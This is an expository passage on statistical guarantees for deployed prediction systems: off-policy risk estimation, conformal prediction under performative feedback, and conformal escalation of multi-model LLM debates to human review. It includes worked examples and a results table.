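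To estimate the risk of a candidate policy, the method builds a table with a row for each policy and a column for each case. Each entry is the probability that the row's policy assigns to the action recorded in that case. The method then alternately rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1, because every case belongs to exactly one place in the sequence. The last row, for the candidate, gives approximate weights for the cases.

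The method then adds a margin for chance error to each candidate's estimated risk. To set the margin, it multiplies each case's contribution to the estimation error by a random number, adds up the results for each candidate, and records the largest total. It repeats this many times and sets the margin at the value that only a share δ of the recorded totals exceed. The same margin covers every candidate, so the operator can choose freely among those whose estimated risk plus margin is at most α. If none passes, the system falls back on a trusted policy.

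The guarantee holds only in the limit of many cases, but the early updates, when there is little data, may be the riskiest. It also applies to each update separately, so with δ = 0.10, two out of 20 updates could, on average, produce a policy that exceeds the target.

Guo and colleagues simulated breast cancer diagnosis and stock selection 500 times each. They set limits of 4% on missed cancers and 10% on picking the worst stock. The method kept to the limits as often as required and had the lowest risk of the methods compared. In a third test, which is closer to abstention, a language model could refuse questions about safety, with a 10% limit on error among answers and δ = 0.20. The method met that target too. But the policies were a fixed series of training checkpoints, so the model's decisions did not affect its later data.

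### When predictions change what people do

These methods assume that the same action in the same situation has the same result under any policy. This assumption can fail when people respond to a system. A bank's lending rule, for instance, affects who gets a loan, and the loan can make a borrower more or less likely to default. Researchers call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcomes they predict.

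*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) describes the strength of this feedback with a number L. If the predictor changes by some distance, the data distribution changes by at most L times that distance. Suppose a loan changes a borrower's chance of default by 20 percentage points, and credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Moving the bank's threshold affects only applicants between the old and new thresholds, so L is 0.2. If applicants are four times as dense near the threshold, L is 0.8.

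The bank may retrain its rule until it reaches an equilibrium, where retraining on the data the rule produces no longer changes it. In a simple model, the average outcome is a + Lθ when the system predicts θ. The prediction matches the outcome at θ = a/(1 − L), so an error of 1 point in estimating a becomes an error of 2 points at equilibrium if L = 0.5, and 10 points if L = 0.9. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so offsetting this takes about

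1/(1 − L)²

times as much data. Mahrous and Di Pietro call this factor the price of performativity. It is 4 for L = 0.5 and 100 for L = 0.9. In simulations with L up to 0.7, the number of cases needed to get within 2 points of the target coverage grew roughly as predicted.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also present the price as a minimum for any informative method, and say that no method can guarantee both coverage and informative sets when L is 1 or more. Their formal conditions support neither claim. A rule that returns an empty set 10% of the time and every candidate otherwise has 90% coverage at any L, and it counts as informative if no more than 10% of sets are required to exclude something. If coverage must instead hold for every calibration sample, informative sets are impossible in some cases even without feedback, such as when predicting a coin flip. The price is therefore better understood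 as a result of finding the equilibrium by retraining, which may not converge when L reaches 1.

Their practical advice, which does not depend on these claims, is to freeze the new predictor, deploy it, and only then collect the calibration cases. Coverage then holds for the data this predictor produces. On data at equilibrium, coverage falls below the target by at most L times the predictor's distance from equilibrium. In a test on credit data with simulated gaming by applicants, coverage with cut-offs from old data fell well below 90% as the gaming increased. Retraining with fresh calibration kept coverage near 90%, but the ranges were wider.

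In this model, people respond to the predictor but not to the conformal threshold. If users start asking different questions because an assistant often abstains, the threshold causes part of the shift. The operator would then have to deploy the threshold along with the predictor before testing the threshold on fresh cases.

### Models that debate before answering

Reading other models' answers can also change a model's scores. In a debate, several models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. Many such systems stop when the models agree, but the models may have led each other to a wrong answer.

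*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a safeguard called Conformal Social Choice. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds. In each round, every model states a probability for each option, and the system averages the three models' probabilities. Split conformal prediction sets a separate cut-off for each round, using 1 minus the average probability as the nonconformity score. The system then follows the single-candidate rule, passing sets with more than one option to a person and empty sets to a full review.

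Suppose the models give option B probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.70, and option C averages 0.23. With a 95% coverage target, the final cut-off for mathematics questions was 0.74, so an option needed an average of at least 0.26 and the system would keep only B. The cut-off for engineering questions was much higher, at 0.995, because the models often gave the right answer almost no probability. An option then needed an average of only 0.005, so the system would keep both B and C and would escalate.

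The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 test questions from eight MMLU-Pro subjects, and 469 of those debates (24%) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. Including the questions on which all three models were wrong from the start, there were 586 cases of wrong consensus. In 81.9% of these, the final prediction set contained more than one option, so the system would have escalated. The table shows how often it would also have escalated when the consensus was right.

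| Subject | Wrong consensus escalated | Right consensus escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Health | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 31.9% |

The system would have escalated about 480 wrong answers and 1,095 right ones. Among the unanimous answers it did not escalate, 4.3% were wrong, compared with 14.6% of all unanimous answers. In law, it escalated nearly every answer and therefore caught nearly all the errors.

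A plain threshold did about as well. Escalating whenever the highest average probability was below 0.95 caught 79.4% of the wrong consensus cases and escalated only 26.8% of the right ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but say their method has the advantage of giving the reviewer a list of remaining options and guaranteeing coverage. The coverage guarantee does not bound the error rate among the answers the system gives.

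The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance. A system that acts as soon as one option is left could act on a wrong answer in any of the four rounds, so the operator would have to divide the allowed 5% error rate among them, at 1.25% each, as with the steps of an agent's run. The 81.9% figure describes the sets after the last round, so a system that stops early might already have acted on some of those wrong answers.

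### Calibrating the whole pipeline as it will run

Wang and colleagues argue that the operator should calibrate the combined output, not the individual models. Even if each model has 90% coverage, the coverage of their average may differ, because it depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. The models' scores also change during the debate. For engineering questions, the cut-off for 95% coverage rose from 0.975 in the first round to 0.995 in the last. An operator who applied the first-round cut-off to the final probabilities would discard options with probabilities between 0.5% and 2.5%, including some right answers, and coverage would fall below the target.

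The calibration runs therefore need to use the same models, prompts, number of rounds and summaries of earlier answers as the deployed system, and to handle faulty output the same way. For example, when the system could not read a model's stated probabilities, it assigned every option the same probability. Coverage also depends on how reliable the other models are. Hu and Su found in September 2026 that coverage calibrated at 90% on models answering alone fell to 74% when the models read peer answers that were all wrong.

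Recalibrating on answers given in that context brought coverage back to 90%, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 of the four options to 3.1. The system then acted by itself on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when the models answered alone. A new cut-off can include right answers that now have low scores, but it cannot raise their scores above those of the wrong answers. The cut-off is also valid only for the mix of reliable and unreliable peers in the new calibration set, so an operator who replaces one of the models has to collect debates with the new one and recalibrate.
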